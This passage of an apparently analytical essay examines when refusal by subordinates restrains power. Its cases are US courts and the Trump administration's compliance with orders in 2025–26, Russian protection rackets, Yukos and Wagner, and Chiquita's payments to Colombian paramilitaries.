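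Soldiers' reluctance to act against civilians restrains a ruler most when he has no second force to send, when the soldiers come from the same population as the crowd, and when a soldier who hesitates can expect to survive. South Korea met all three conditions in 2024, while Iran's rulers had spent more than four decades making sure that their country did not. A ruler can therefore weaken this restraint long before any crisis by choosing whom he depends on, without breaking a law that anyone is likely to enforce. Automated security forces would take this method further.

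How widely soldiers must refuse orders to protect civilians also depends on a country's institutions. In Seoul, an hour's delay by a few dozen officers may have been enough, because the National Assembly could vote to end martial law and the public would know that it had. In Tehran, only a mutiny across several forces would have protected the crowds, and anyone who might have started one had no reason to think that others would follow.

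## United States courts and the president, 2025 and 2026

Disputes between American courts and President Donald Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, have lasted for months or years, whereas the officers in Seoul needed to stall for about an hour before a vote showed that their orders were illegal. By May 2026, Trump's opponents had filed more than 700 lawsuits against his administration over tariffs, deportations, spending cuts and mass dismissals. Judges had blocked its actions, at least temporarily, in about 250 of them. A president who loses in court still commands the officials who must carry out the ruling.

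### How a court order binds a government

Someone harmed by a government action can ask a federal district court, the lowest federal court, for an *injunction*, an order to do something or to stop doing it. In an emergency the judge may first issue a temporary restraining order, which usually lasts about two weeks. The government can appeal to a circuit court and then to the Supreme Court, and it can ask either court for a *stay*, which suspends the order during the appeal. Without a stay, it must obey even an order it thinks is wrong. Just Security reported that in January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, then chief federal judge in Minnesota, reminded Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains and deports immigrants, that it must follow court orders "unless and until they are overturned or vacated".

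A judge can hold officials who disobey in contempt. Civil contempt pressures them to obey through penalties, such as a daily fine or jail, that end when they comply. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience. The judge must first ask the Justice Department to prosecute and can appoint a private lawyer if it declines, but the president can pardon anyone the court convicts. In 2017 Trump pardoned Joe Arpaio, an Arizona sheriff who had defied an order about immigration arrests.

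Jailing an official also requires someone to make the arrest, normally the US Marshals Service. The marshals must by law carry out the courts' orders, but they belong to the Justice Department, and the president appoints their director. No judge appears to have sent marshals to arrest a senior official of this administration, so nobody knows whether they would obey the judge or the administration if the two conflicted.

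Judges have mostly relied on threats of contempt. CNN looked at some two dozen Minnesota cases in which judges had raised contempt or noncompliance, and found that the issue was usually resolved once government lawyers fixed the problem (Cole, 2026, *Judges are regularly threatening contempt charges against the DOJ in immigration cases*). A few judges have found the government in contempt. In September 2026 a judge appointed by Trump held the administration in contempt for sending the same 19-year-old asylum seeker to El Salvador twice, the second time against three court orders (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump's own appointee holds his admin in contempt*). A month later a judge in Pennsylvania held three senior officials in civil contempt after immigration officers rearrested a man whom a court had freed (Boyle, 2026, *Pa. Judge Holds Feds In Civil Contempt In Immigration Case*).

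### How often officials have disobeyed

Several organisations have tried to count how often the administration has defied court orders, and their totals differ mainly because they counted different things. The Washington Post counted suits in which someone had accused officials of defying or frustrating a ruling, according to Scottish Legal News' *Trump administration accused of flouting court rulings in over 50 cases*. The Associated Press (AP) counted only suits in which a district judge had ruled that the government was violating an order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (2026). Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2026) includes some cases in which a judge voiced concern without making a formal finding.

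Two other counts each cover one district. Davis Vanguard's *Federal Judges Confront DOJ’s Growing Noncompliance Amid Mass Deportation Push* (2026) reports that the government's lawyers in New Jersey had to list their violations for a judge. In Minnesota, Schiltz compiled a list from his colleagues' cases, and The Daily Beast's *Trump Judge Condemns ICE Over ‘Unimaginable’ Failures* gives the corrected total.

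| Count | What it counted | Number | Out of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Post, July 2025 | Suits with an accusation of defiance | 57 | 165 suits with a substantive ruling against the government |
| AP, May 2026 | Suits in which a judge found a violation | 31 | About 250 suits in which a court blocked an action |
| Just Security, March 2026 | Cases with a judge's concern or finding | 34 | No total |
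| New Jersey, February 2026 | Violations the government admitted in immigration cases | More than 50 | 547 cases |
| Minnesota, February 2026 | Violations in immigration detention cases | 210, in 143 cases | No total |

The Post's figure comes to about 35% and AP's to about 12%. They differ mostly because the Post counted accusations and AP counted findings, so AP's is the better basis for a claim that officials broke an order. Even AP's figure is far above the past rate. Legal scholars and former judges told AP that they could recall at most a few violations over the full term of any other recent president.

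The first three counts leave out most individual detention cases, where violations are more numerous. Just Security had found at least 740 such cases by June 2026, and the true number is probably higher. Lawfare, a legal publication that keeps its own database, notes that each judge deals with one detainee at a time and that nobody keeps a coordinated public record apart from the lists in New Jersey and Minnesota.

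Many violations appear to result from disorganisation rather than deliberate disobedience. The New Jersey list included 12 missed deadlines for bond hearings and 17 transfers out of state after a judge had forbidden them. The official who submitted it apologised and called the violations unintentional. In December 2026 a judge in Texas considered the case of a man who was still in Honduras after ICE had flown him there despite the judge's order. The judge accepted that the officials had not meant to disobey, said he would have allowed the deportation if they had asked, and did not hold anyone in contempt.

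Other violations were plainly deliberate. In 2025 a judge barred the Department of Homeland Security from requiring states to cooperate on immigration to get disaster money. The department kept the condition on some grants and added that the condition would apply if a higher court overturned the injunction. The judge, a George W. Bush appointee, called this "ham-handed". The law professors Daniel Deacon and Leah Litman call such conduct "legalistic noncompliance", a term that Lawfare's *The Chaos and Cruelty of DVD v. DHS* applies to delays, hyper-technical readings of rulings and claims of confusion. It lets officials disobey a court without admitting it, so judges have to spend weeks establishing that they disobeyed.

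### The administration's case

The White House says that it obeys lawful rulings and that many of the district judges' orders were unlawful. Will Chamberlain, a conservative lawyer, told AP that officials are "generally complying, appealing and winning". Higher courts have given the administration some support. In 15 of the 31 suits AP identified, an appeals court or the Supreme Court allowed the underlying policy, limited the judge's efforts to correct or punish the violation, or did both. The administration had made 21 emergency applications to the Supreme Court in 2025 by September, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agenda Stuck in Legal Wrangling Despite Supreme Court Wins*. An undated tally in Lawfare's *Trump Administration Litigation Tracker* lists 18 times the justices stayed or vacated a lower court's order and two times they upheld one against the government.

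That answers the complaint that the policies were illegal better than the complaint that officials disobeyed the courts. If an official ignores an order in March and a higher court overturns it in June, the official still ignored it, and the people it protected went without protection for three months. Justice Sonia Sotomayor made a related objection in a 2025 dissent, writing that each time the Court "rewards noncompliance with discretionary relief", it erodes respect for courts. WTOP News' *Takeaways from AP report on Trump administration's defiance of lower court orders* (2026) quotes the dissent. Officials did eventually back down in about a third of AP's cases.

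The administration won its largest procedural victory in *Trump v. CASA* in June 2025. The Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that district judges generally may not block a policy for people who are not part of the lawsuit. The government had argued that one of several hundred district judges should not be able to halt a national policy, especially when challengers can choose where to sue. Presidents of both parties had made the same complaint. People can still sue together as a class, but a 1996 law bars class-wide injunctions in challenges to immigration detention.

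Under a policy adopted in July 2025, ICE began to hold many immigrants without the bond hearings at which judges had often released people like them. Each detainee has to challenge this separately through a *habeas corpus* petition, which makes the government justify holding someone. By 17 November 2026 district courts had ruled in more than 26,600 such cases, at least 22,150 of them (about 83%) against the government, according to One First's *266. The Attorney General Jumps the Shark (Again)*. By August, 469 judges had rejected the government's reading of the law and about 54 had accepted it.

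The government could obey every one of those 22,150 rulings and still detain the next person on the same grounds, so counts of compliance don't show whether the policy has changed. ICE also re-arrested at least 20 people after a court freed them, including seven in Minnesota who had not yet left the building, according to Guardian findings reported in IBTimes UK's *ICE Re-Arrests Freed Migrants in Trump's Crackdown*.

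### The emergency tariffs

In February and April 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on goods from nearly every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. No president had used it for tariffs before. Learning Resources, an Illinois educational toy company, sued, as did other importers and a group of states. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs from May but let the government keep collecting them during the appeals.

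On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that the law does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the main opinion, and two of Trump's three appointees joined the majority. Trump denounced the justices but signed an order ending the tariffs, and customs officers stopped collecting them on 24 February.

Trump imposed a new tariff the same day under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a surcharge of up to 15% for 150 days unless Congress extends it. His trade officials also opened investigations into dozens of trading partners under Section 301 of the same act, which permits tariffs in response to unfair practices. The ruling did not affect tariffs on steel, cars and some other goods, which rested on a separate national security law.

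The justices did not say how importers should get their money back. In March a judge of the Court of International Trade, which hears customs disputes, ordered refunds, and in April the customs agency opened an online claims system. The agency had told the court that about 330,000 importers had paid roughly $166 billion. The refunds go to whoever paid the agency, so shoppers who paid higher prices have no direct claim.

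The ruling weakened Trump's power over tariffs, even though new tariffs replaced the old ones. As he had read the emergency law, he could set any rate on any country overnight and threaten to double it the next morning. The other laws cap the rate, set a time limit or require an investigation first, so he lost much of the speed that had made the threats useful. But they still let him tax imports, which made it easier for him to obey the ruling. The case is therefore weaker evidence about what he would do if a ruling left him no other way to get what he wanted.

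Refusal to pay or collect the tariffs played almost no part in stopping them. Importers paid for a year because customs would otherwise have held their goods, and customs staff collected the money until the president told them to stop. The formal restraint worked slowly, and it worked partly because the harm was mostly money, which a court can order the government to return.

### Two planes to El Salvador

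On 14 March 2025 Trump secretly signed an order invoking the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law, against Venezuelans whom his administration accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. The next day, Judge James Boasberg held an urgent hearing in Washington and asked the Justice Department's lawyer, Drew Ensign, whether deportation flights were about to leave. Ensign did not know. Two planes took off during a break for him to find out, according to the timeline in Law Dork's *D.C. Circuit Trump appointees again block contempt inquiry* (2026).

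Boasberg told Ensign that the planes had to turn around. His written order, issued shortly afterwards, banned the removals but did not mention planes already in the air. The planes flew on, and officials handed the men to a maximum-security prison in El Salvador. A CBS News investigation later found that most of the Venezuelans sent there had no apparent criminal record (CBS News, *Appeals court shuts down criminal contempt probe over deportation flights*). The Venezuelans stayed in the prison until July, when a prisoner exchange with Venezuela freed them.

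In April 2025 the Supreme Court vacated Boasberg's order, ruling that the men should have filed habeas petitions in the district where the government held them. Boasberg still pursued contempt, because the order had been in force on the night of the flights. He found probable cause that officials had committed criminal contempt, and the administration has been trying to stop his inquiry ever since. The administration later said that Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, had decided not to bring the men back.

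On 14 April 2026, two appeals judges appointed by Trump ordered Boasberg to end the inquiry, over a third judge's dissent. According to Colorado Politics' *Appeals court shuts down Boasberg contempt inquiry into Trump administration* (2026), they reasoned that a court cannot convict people for breaking an unclear order, and that Boasberg's written order did not clearly forbid handing the men to El Salvador. They also objected to a judge questioning officials about national security decisions.

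The point about clarity is serious, because criminal law normally gives defendants the benefit of the doubt when an order is unclear. But the judge had spoken plainly in the courtroom, and the inquiry was meant to find out whether officials had misunderstood him or had looked for an interpretation that would let the planes continue. The panel stopped it before Ensign or anyone else had testified. In *Chief Judge Boasberg's Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove* (2026), the law professor Marty Lederman, a former Justice Department official, accused the panel of effectively condoning a plot to disable judicial review.

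The full appeals court reheard the case on 29 September. Most of its judges seemed inclined to let Boasberg continue his contempt inquiry, according to News From The States' *Appeals court poised to allow contempt probe of DHS deportation flights* (2026). The Justice Department's lawyer proposed that Boasberg refer Noem, who had left office by then, for contempt and not pursue anyone else (Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry*). The court had apparently not ruled by early December, more than 20 months after the flights.

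### Lawyers who would not sign

Almost everything the government does in court needs a lawyer's signature, and a lawyer who knowingly misleads a judge can lose the right to practise. This gives government lawyers a reason and an opportunity to refuse to file claims they know are misleading.

In April 2025, Erez Reuveni, a Justice Department lawyer, admitted in court that officials had made a mistake in deporting Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador, which an immigration judge had forbidden. His superiors suspended him and then dismissed him. Reuveni later alleged that Emil Bove, a senior official, had told colleagues before the March deportation flights that they might have to ignore court orders. Bove denied advising anyone to do so, and the Senate confirmed him as an appeals judge in July 2025.

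Reuveni's case fits the soldier's calculation from the previous section, where R is the punishment for refusing an illegal order and F is the punishment for obeying it. Reuveni lost his job within days, while the officials who let the planes fly on have so far faced only an inquiry that higher courts keep interrupting. It is surprising that anyone refuses when R is certain and F is remote.

In February 2025 Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, ordered federal prosecutors in New York to drop corruption charges against the city's mayor, Eric Adams, partly so that Adams could help with immigration enforcement. Danielle Sassoon, who led the office, resigned, as did at least six other prosecutors in New York and Washington. Bove then told a group of Justice Department lawyers in Washington that one of them had to sign the request to dismiss the charges. One agreed, reportedly to protect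 the others, and the department filed the request on 14 February, four days after Bove's order. In April a judge dismissed the charges but barred the government from bringing them again, although the department had asked to keep that option. His decision drew on Sassoon's letter of protest. The resignations did not save the prosecution, but they probably helped to stop the administration from using the threat of renewed charges to influence the mayor.

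Refusal had a larger effect in Virginia. Trump wanted charges against James Comey, a former director of the FBI, and Letitia James, New York's attorney general. Erik Siebert, the chief federal prosecutor in eastern Virginia, doubted the evidence and left under pressure in September 2025. Trump chose Lindsey Halligan, a White House aide who had never prosecuted a case, to replace him. She presented the Comey case to a grand jury and signed the indictment a few days before the time limit for charging him expired. In November a judge ruled that her appointment was unlawful and dismissed the cases against Comey and James. Because no other prosecutor had signed the Comey indictment, it was invalid, and the time limit for a new one had probably passed. Two grand juries of ordinary citizens then declined to charge James again. The government appealed the dismissals.

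The two cases differed in how easily the administration could find a substitute for the prosecutors who refused. In New York, any one of many lawyers could sign, and the administration found one in four days. In Virginia, the refusal was harder to get around because the law restricted who could hold the office, there was a deadline, and a grand jury had to agree.

Most government lawyers who left did so more quietly, with mixed results. Reuters reported in July 2025 that 69 of the roughly 110 lawyers in the unit that defends federal policies in court had left or were about to. At least six prosecutors in Minnesota resigned in January 2026, during a large immigration operation, over pressure to investigate the widow of a woman an ICE agent had shot dead. The state's federal court received more than 400 detention cases that month. In February a lawyer on loan from ICE to the prosecutors' office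 told a judge she almost wished he would hold her in contempt so she could sleep.

The shortage of government lawyers probably made the government less likely to obey court orders. When a judge orders a detainee's release, a government lawyer has to read the order, find the right officer and insist that the officer comply. With too few lawyers, some orders go unread. New Jersey's officials blamed the volume of cases for their violations. A lawyer who resigns out of conscience may leave some detainees worse off, because she was the person most likely to get the order carried out. In some districts, according to the LPE Project, the remaining lawyers stopped defending the detention policy and in effect conceded the cases. These concessions freed individual detainees but did not change the policy.

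On 24 November 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche directed lawyers from the Justice Department's antitrust, civil rights, environmental and other divisions to help with more than 97,000 habeas petitions from immigration detainees, about 10,000 of which had arrived since October. These divisions have roughly 2,000 litigators, according to CBS News' *Inundated by thousands of ICE detainee lawsuits, DOJ directs non-immigration attorneys* (2026). The administration still needs lawyers to respond to these petitions, which leaves them less time for their usual cases.

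The administration has had less trouble finding people to make the arrests. With a $75 billion budget increase, ICE grew from about 10,000 officers to 22,000. In December the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, found that the agency had sent thousands of poorly trained deportation officers into the field. If an officer had objected to an arrest, any of thousands of new colleagues could have made it instead.

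## Businesses that use violence: Russia in the 1990s and Chiquita in Colombia

The importers who challenged Trump's tariffs sued because they expected to get their money back. A Russian trader in 1992 whose customer refused to pay had little reason to expect a court to help. Private business had been legal for only a few years, and Russian judges had almost no experience with disputes between private firms. Many traders paid someone to frighten the debtor instead. By 2010 Russian firms were bringing more than a million cases a year to court, although few of them thought the courts had improved much. The reasons for that change help show when rich people and companies choose law over force. Chiquita, the American banana company, paid a Colombian paramilitary group from 1997 to 2004, although it answered to far stronger courts at home.

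### Buying a "roof"

The sociologist Volkov (1998), in *Who Is Strong When the State Is Weak*, used interviews with businessmen, police officers and members of criminal groups to explain how Russian gangs made a living from force. The gangs began by demanding cash from market traders in 1987 and 1988, when the Soviet government was allowing small private businesses. The police did little to stop them because they generally thought private traders did not deserve protection. Many traders also had reason to avoid the police, because their starting money had come from illegal deals.

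Gangs that collected money every month claimed to offer something in return, if only protection from other gangs. Their clients soon wanted them to collect debts, check on business partners and settle disputes too. Russians called such a protector a *krysha*, or "roof". Before two firms signed a large contract, each asked who protected the other. The protectors then met, checked that each belonged to the group he named, and guaranteed the deal. If one firm failed to pay, the protectors met again. They had good reason to agree on compensation, because a gun battle was expensive and damaged the firms that both gangs relied on for income. A roof typically cost 20–30% of the client's profit, and gangs kept about half of any debt they recovered.

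A gang's name was worth a lot of money. Volkov tells of a young man who killed the manager of a St Petersburg airport for $500 and the right to say that he belonged to the Murmansk group. Once people feared a name, its holder seldom had to hurt anyone. Some gangs came to resemble Olson's settled bandit. They started by taking quick cash, later put a bookkeeper into the client's firm and took a fixed share of its profit, and in some cases eventually bought shares and joined the board.

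A law of March 1992 allowed private companies to sell protection. By the end of 1997 Russia had about 10,200 of them, with 140,600 employees. Former KGB officers held roughly half of the senior posts in the large companies, and former policemen and military intelligence officers held most of the rest. The companies usually charged less than gangs did to recover a debt, and they dealt with gangs constantly. The director of one Moscow company recalled that a gang had thrown a grenade into the company's office during a dispute over a client.

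In Russia in the 1990s, people who wanted to hire men to use violence were hardly restrained by refusals, because if one man turned down a job, another would take it. The Soviet Union had trained large numbers of boxers, wrestlers and security officers, and many of them lost their income when it collapsed.

Nobody knows how much of the economy the gangs controlled. In 1994 the interior ministry estimated that they owned or controlled 40,000 businesses. American scholars later pointed out that this was four times the number of medium and large firms that Russia had privatised by then, so the ministry had either exaggerated or counted mostly small shops. Surveys are more useful. In a 1996–97 survey cited by Volkov, 53% of entrepreneurs said they regularly paid for protection, though some of that money went to legal companies.

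### Murder in the aluminium business

The most valuable businesses attracted more violence than market stalls did. Siberia's aluminium smelters were valuable because they bought cheap electricity from Soviet-built dams and could sell their metal abroad at world prices. In the early 1990s it was often unclear who owned them. Those competing for them included factory managers, local strongmen and Trans-World, a London metals trader that worked with the brothers Lev and Mikhail Chernoy.

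In 1995 several people involved in the struggle over the Krasnoyarsk smelter were murdered. Vadim Yafyasov, a banker who had just become a deputy director there, was killed in April. Oleg Kantor, the head of his bank, was killed in July, and Felix Lvov, who had represented an American rival of Trans-World, in September. Trans-World and the Chernoys denied any part in the violence, and investigators solved few of the killings. Roman Abramovich, who later became one of the industry's largest owners, told a London court that he had hesitated to enter it because someone was being murdered every three days.

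In 2000 Abramovich and his partners bought several smelters and merged them with those of Oleg Deripaska. The new company, Rusal, produced about 70% of Russia's aluminium, and the killings largely stopped. That fits the idea that owners stop using force once they have settled who owns what. But Vladimir Putin became president in the same year, so it is impossible to tell from the aluminium case alone whether the merger or the new government reduced the killings.

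Abramovich was in the London court because Boris Berezovsky, a former ally, had sued him for more than $5 billion. Berezovsky said that Abramovich had pressured him into selling shares in an oil company too cheaply and had cheated him over Rusal. Abramovich replied that Berezovsky had owned no such shares and that he had paid Berezovsky large sums for a *krysha*, mainly political protection. In 2012 the judge accepted Abramovich's account.

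### From gangs to policemen

*Threats to Property Rights in Russia* (Gans-Morse, 2012) draws on 90 interviews with businesspeople, lawyers and security agencies in 2009, and on a 2010 survey of 301 firms in eight cities. It compares the results with older surveys and records.

| Measure | 1990s | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Businesspeople murdered in a year, Moscow and surrounding regions | 217 (1997) | 33 (2005) |
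| Firms that sometimes or often faced threats or physical coercion | About 40% (1997) | Under 5% (2010) |
| Small businesses in contact with a criminal racket | Over 40%, within six months (1996) | Under 8%, within three years (2010) |
| Cases that firms brought in the commercial courts | About 200,000 (1994) | Over 1 million (2010) |

The surveys covered different kinds of firms, and gangs may have driven the worst-hit ones out of business before 2010. But the fall is very large, and the murder figures do not depend on what managers will tell interviewers. When Gans-Morse asked about gangs, a typical reply was "Mafia, please–that was so 1990s!", according to a review of his later book, *Property Rights In Post-Soviet Russia* (2018).

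Many firms hired the police after they stopped using gangs and before they turned to the courts. By the early 2000s, criminal gangs had only about 10–20% of the protection market, and the police, the security services and agencies with ties to them had most of the rest. Instead of burning down a rival's shop, a businessman with a grudge could pay a fire inspector to close it for a week. Diplomats at the American embassy in Moscow reported that business owners preferred official protectors, who had more guns than the gangs and the law on their side. In the 2010 survey, 17% of firms admitted using law enforcement officers unofficially in the previous three years, and nearly 14% had used informal connections in the courts.

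### Why firms went to court

A stronger state only partly explains why Russian firms turned from gangs to courts. Firms could not use commercial courts until Russia set them up in the first half of the 1990s, when it also adopted a new civil code, and Putin later spent much more on courts and police. But the gangs were already losing ground in the mid-1990s, when the state was close to its weakest. *Demand for Law and the Security of Property Rights* (Gans-Morse 2017) also found that firms' opinion of the courts' honesty and efficiency barely improved between 1999 and 2005, while their use of the courts kept rising. The number of cases between firms rose by less than 10% when a financial crisis in 1998 left many bills unpaid, but by nearly 80% in the crisis of 2009.

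Gans-Morse thinks going to court became less risky for firms, mainly because they began to pay their taxes. A company that hides half of its sales cannot safely let a judge see its accounts. In 1999, 42% of managers in an international survey thought a typical Russian firm declared at least 90% of its sales, and by 2005 the share was 65%. In his own survey, Gans-Morse asked managers to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to use various methods in a property dispute. Firms that appeared to evade taxes rated themselves about half a point less likely to sue than other firms and three quarters of a point more likely to turn to a gang, though the difference in suing was only weakly significant. Better courts might instead have led firms to pay their taxes, but firms' low opinion of the courts makes that less likely.

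Ownership also became more settled. Privatisation had scattered shares among workers, managers and investment funds, so whoever controlled a factory had reason to strip its assets before someone else did. In 1995 fewer than 15% of industrial firms had a majority shareholder, but by the mid-2000s about three quarters did. An owner who expects to keep a factory gains more by investing in it than by stripping it, and a reputation for violence can deter lenders.

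The survey supports this argument only in part. Among the 78 privatised firms in it, those with a controlling owner were less inclined to use corrupt officials. But they were no less inclined to hire gangs, and there was no clear sign that they were more willing to sue. With so few firms, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

A firm's choice also depends on what it expects others to do, and Gans-Morse built a simple model of this. The figures below are invented to fit it. Two firms dispute an asset worth 100. If both sue or both use force, each has an even chance of winning. When both sue, legal costs and the risk of exposing their own tax evasion reduce the asset's value to 80, so each can expect 40. When both use force, damage and bribes reduce the value to 40 and the state confiscates the asset one time in ten, so each can expect 18. If one uses force and the other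 sues, the firm using force takes the asset and can expect 36. The other gets it back one time in ten, so it can expect 8.

| | The other firm sues | The other firm uses force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sue | 40 | 8 |
| Use force | 36 | 18 |

A firm does best by doing what it expects the other firm to do, whether that is suing or using force. With these figures, it should sue once it thinks more than 71% of firms do. Suppose firms clean up their accounts, so that going to court reduces the prize by only 10. The threshold drops to 50%, even though the judges are no better. Some firms then switch to suing, others notice, and the change spreads.

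Russian managers described something similar. A foreigner who had worked in the steel industry recalled his director's view that a company that sent gunmen after others would soon have gunmen sent after it. In 2010, 66% of firms agreed that most of their business partners tried to follow the law, while only 31% thought this had been true ten years earlier. Firms may have remembered the past as worse than it was, but the difference is large.

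Changed costs and expectations therefore explain the rise in lawsuits better than a stronger state does. But the state probably contributed more to the decline of the gangs than Gans-Morse allows. Policemen, who could arrest their competitors, took over the gangs' customers for profit. Officials could also push businesses towards criminals. Frye and Zhuravskaya's *Rackets, Regulation and the Rule of Law* surveyed shopkeepers in three Russian cities and found that those who faced heavier regulation were more likely to have contact with a racket.

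### Yukos

Officials displaced the gangs and then became the main threat to property themselves. In the 2010 survey, a quarter of firms said a government agency had violated their rights when collecting fines or payments, and about one in 17 said they had faced charges for crimes they did not commit. A small businessman told Gans-Morse that bandits had at least been easy to recognise, while more than 50 organisations in Moscow now had the right to inspect a company and stop its work.

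The richest owners had more to fear from the Kremlin. Putin reportedly told them in 2000 that they could keep their property if they stayed out of politics. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who controlled the oil company Yukos and was then the richest man in Russia, gave money to opposition parties. At a televised meeting in February 2003, he complained to Putin about official corruption. Armed agents arrested him that October for fraud and tax evasion, and the tax authorities claimed more than $20 billion from Yukos. In December 2004 the government auctioned the company's main production unit. An unknown firm registered in the provincial city of Tver bought it for $9.4 billion, and within days the state oil company Rosneft bought that firm. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison before Putin pardoned him in 2013.

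The government had a real tax case. Yukos had avoided large amounts of tax through trading companies in low-tax regions, and in 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Russia could pursue the company for the money. But the court found that the penalties and the speed of collection were disproportionate. In 2014 international arbitrators in The Hague concluded that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets, and awarded the company's former majority shareholders $50 billion. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal in October 2025, but Russia has refused to pay.

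Other owners became more careful. Abramovich sold his oil company to state-owned Gazprom in 2005, and the share of Russia's oil produced by majority state-owned companies rose from 10% in 2000 to 42% in 2008. In 2008 Putin accused the steel company Mechel of overcharging and suggested sending a doctor to its owner, who had missed a meeting because of illness. Mechel's shares fell by 38%. Seizures have become more common since 2022. The Moscow law firm NSP estimated in 2025 that the state had taken assets worth about 3.9 trillion roubles, or $50 billion, in three years.

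These cases are not typical of Russian business, and Gans-Morse warns against judging it by the fate of a few tycoons. A firm with an unpaid invoice could usually get an ordinary ruling from a commercial court, because nobody powerful cared about the result. Even good lawyers could not get Khodorkovsky such a ruling. Russian courts therefore came to settle disputes between businesses, but they did not limit what the president could do to a business.

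### Prigozhin's army

In 2023 one rich Russian, Yevgeny Prigozhin, still had an army. He had made much of his money from state catering contracts and had founded the Wagner Group, whose fighters served Russian interests in Syria, Africa and Ukraine. Russian law bans mercenaries, so Wagner could operate only as long as the Kremlin wanted it to. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered groups like Wagner to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's independence.

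Prigozhin mutinied on the night of 23 June. His men took over a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don almost without a fight, and a column drove to within about 200 km of Moscow, shooting down several aircraft on the way. Most of the regular soldiers it passed did not try to stop it, and no large unit joined it. Prigozhin turned back the next evening, after the president of Belarus arranged a deal that promised him exile and no charges.

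A few days later Putin said the state had fully funded Wagner, paying 86 billion roubles (about $1 billion) over the previous year. On 23 August Prigozhin's plane crashed north of Moscow, killing all ten people on board. American officials thought an explosion had brought it down. The Kremlin denied any involvement, and Russian investigators have not published a convincing explanation. The defence ministry absorbed many of Wagner's fighters.

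Prigozhin could threaten Putin because Russia's war had made the state dependent on his men. But he paid them largely with the state's money, and he could not have kept them for long without it. In the 1990s a rich Russian could hire violent men from dozens of groups, but by 2023 nobody could keep a private force of any size without the president's consent. The change probably saved many lives in Russian business, but it also left business owners with no way to resist the president, in the courts or outside them.

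### Chiquita's payments

Chiquita grew bananas in Urabá, in north-western Colombia, where left-wing guerrillas and right-wing paramilitaries were fighting for control. The company had paid the guerrillas for years. By 1997 the paramilitaries were driving them out, and Carlos Castaño, the leader of the United Self-Defense Forces of Colombia (AUC), met a manager of Chiquita's Colombian subsidiary and asked for money. Over the next seven years the subsidiary paid the AUC more than 100 times. The payments totalled over $1.7 million, according to Freshfields' *The 11th Circuit Casts Doubt on Terrorism Jury Verdict* (2026). Partners in Justice describes the families who later sued Chiquita as relatives of trade unionists, banana workers, activists and others whom paramilitaries had targeted.

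In September 2001 the United States listed the AUC as a terrorist organisation, which made Chiquita's payments to it a crime under American law. In February 2003 Chiquita's outside lawyers told it to stop paying. That April its representatives voluntarily disclosed the payments to the Justice Department, where officials told them that the payments were illegal. The company kept paying until February 2004 and sold the subsidiary that June. In March 2007 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $25 million fine. The Justice Department charged none of its executives.

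Families began to sue in American courts in 2007. In 2014 an appeals court rejected their claims under a US human rights statute because the killings had happened abroad, so the families continued under Colombian law. In 2019 the trial judge dismissed the first test cases for lack of admissible evidence. In 2022 another appeals panel found that the families had enough evidence that the AUC had killed their relatives, their lawyer told Courthouse News.

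The first trial began in Florida on 24 April 2024 and covered nine victims. On 10 June the jury found Chiquita liable and awarded $38.3 million to the families of eight of them. It was the first time an American jury had held a major US corporation liable for complicity in such abuses abroad, according to the National Security Archive (2024), whose researcher gave evidence. In October the trial judge upheld the award and rejected the argument that Colombian law limited damages for pain and suffering, according to Bloomberg Law's *Landmark Verdict Upheld in Chiquita Colombia Killings Case* (2024).

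In July 2025, a Colombian court convicted seven former executives of Chiquita and its subsidiary of financing the AUC and sentenced each to just over 11 years in prison. They could still appeal. At least two are Americans, so Colombia may need help from the United States to imprison them.

Meanwhile Chiquita had appealed against the American verdict. It argued, among other things, that the judge had let the jury find it responsible on too weak a link between its payments and the killings (Bolado, 2025, *Chiquita Wants New Trial In $38M Paramilitary Case*). At a hearing on 30 January 2026, two of the appeals judges worried instead that the trial judge had filled gaps in Colombian law with federal rules when he should have used Florida's (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Chiquita Paramilitary Verdict Hangs Over Choice-of-Law Clash*). The law firm Freshfields thought afterwards that the court might overturn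 the verdict. If it did, the families could face another trial, more than 20 years after the killings.

### Was Chiquita a victim?

Chiquita has always said that it paid because of threats against its workers, a defence summarised in FreshFruitPortal's *Chiquita’s appeal rejected by federal court*. The threat was believable because Castaño commanded thousands of armed men and both sides in the war had murdered banana workers. But Marco Simons, a lawyer for some of the families, said on Democracy Now! that the company had paid voluntarily because it wanted the AUC to protect it from the guerrillas and keep the region calm.

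Volkov distinguished extortion, in which the victim gets nothing in return, from a protection racket, in which he pays regularly and receives some service. Chiquita's payments may have started nearer to extortion and become more like a purchase. The jury did not accept that threats had left the company without a reasonable alternative, which is understandable given how long the payments lasted. A manager who pays to save his workers on a particular day has a strong excuse, but after seven years he has had time to make other arrangements. Chiquita could also sell its farms, as it eventually did, whereas a shopkeeper in St Petersburg usually could not move his business beyond a gang's reach.

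The AUC's violence also affected people who might have restrained the company by refusing to work. Urabá's banana workers were strongly unionised and could stop the harvest by striking. When paramilitaries murder union organisers, fewer workers dare to strike, and the employer depends less on their consent. The families did not have to prove that Chiquita wanted this.

### What the payments cost the company

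| Consequence | Size | Years after the last payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US criminal fine, 2007 | $25 million | 3 |
| US jury award, 2024 | $38.3 million for eight deaths | 20 |
| Colombian sentences, 2025 | Just over 11 years in prison for each of seven people | 21 |

American prosecutors calculated that the Colombian subsidiary had earned $49.4 million between September 2001 and January 2004, when the payments were illegal under US law. The fine was about half that amount.

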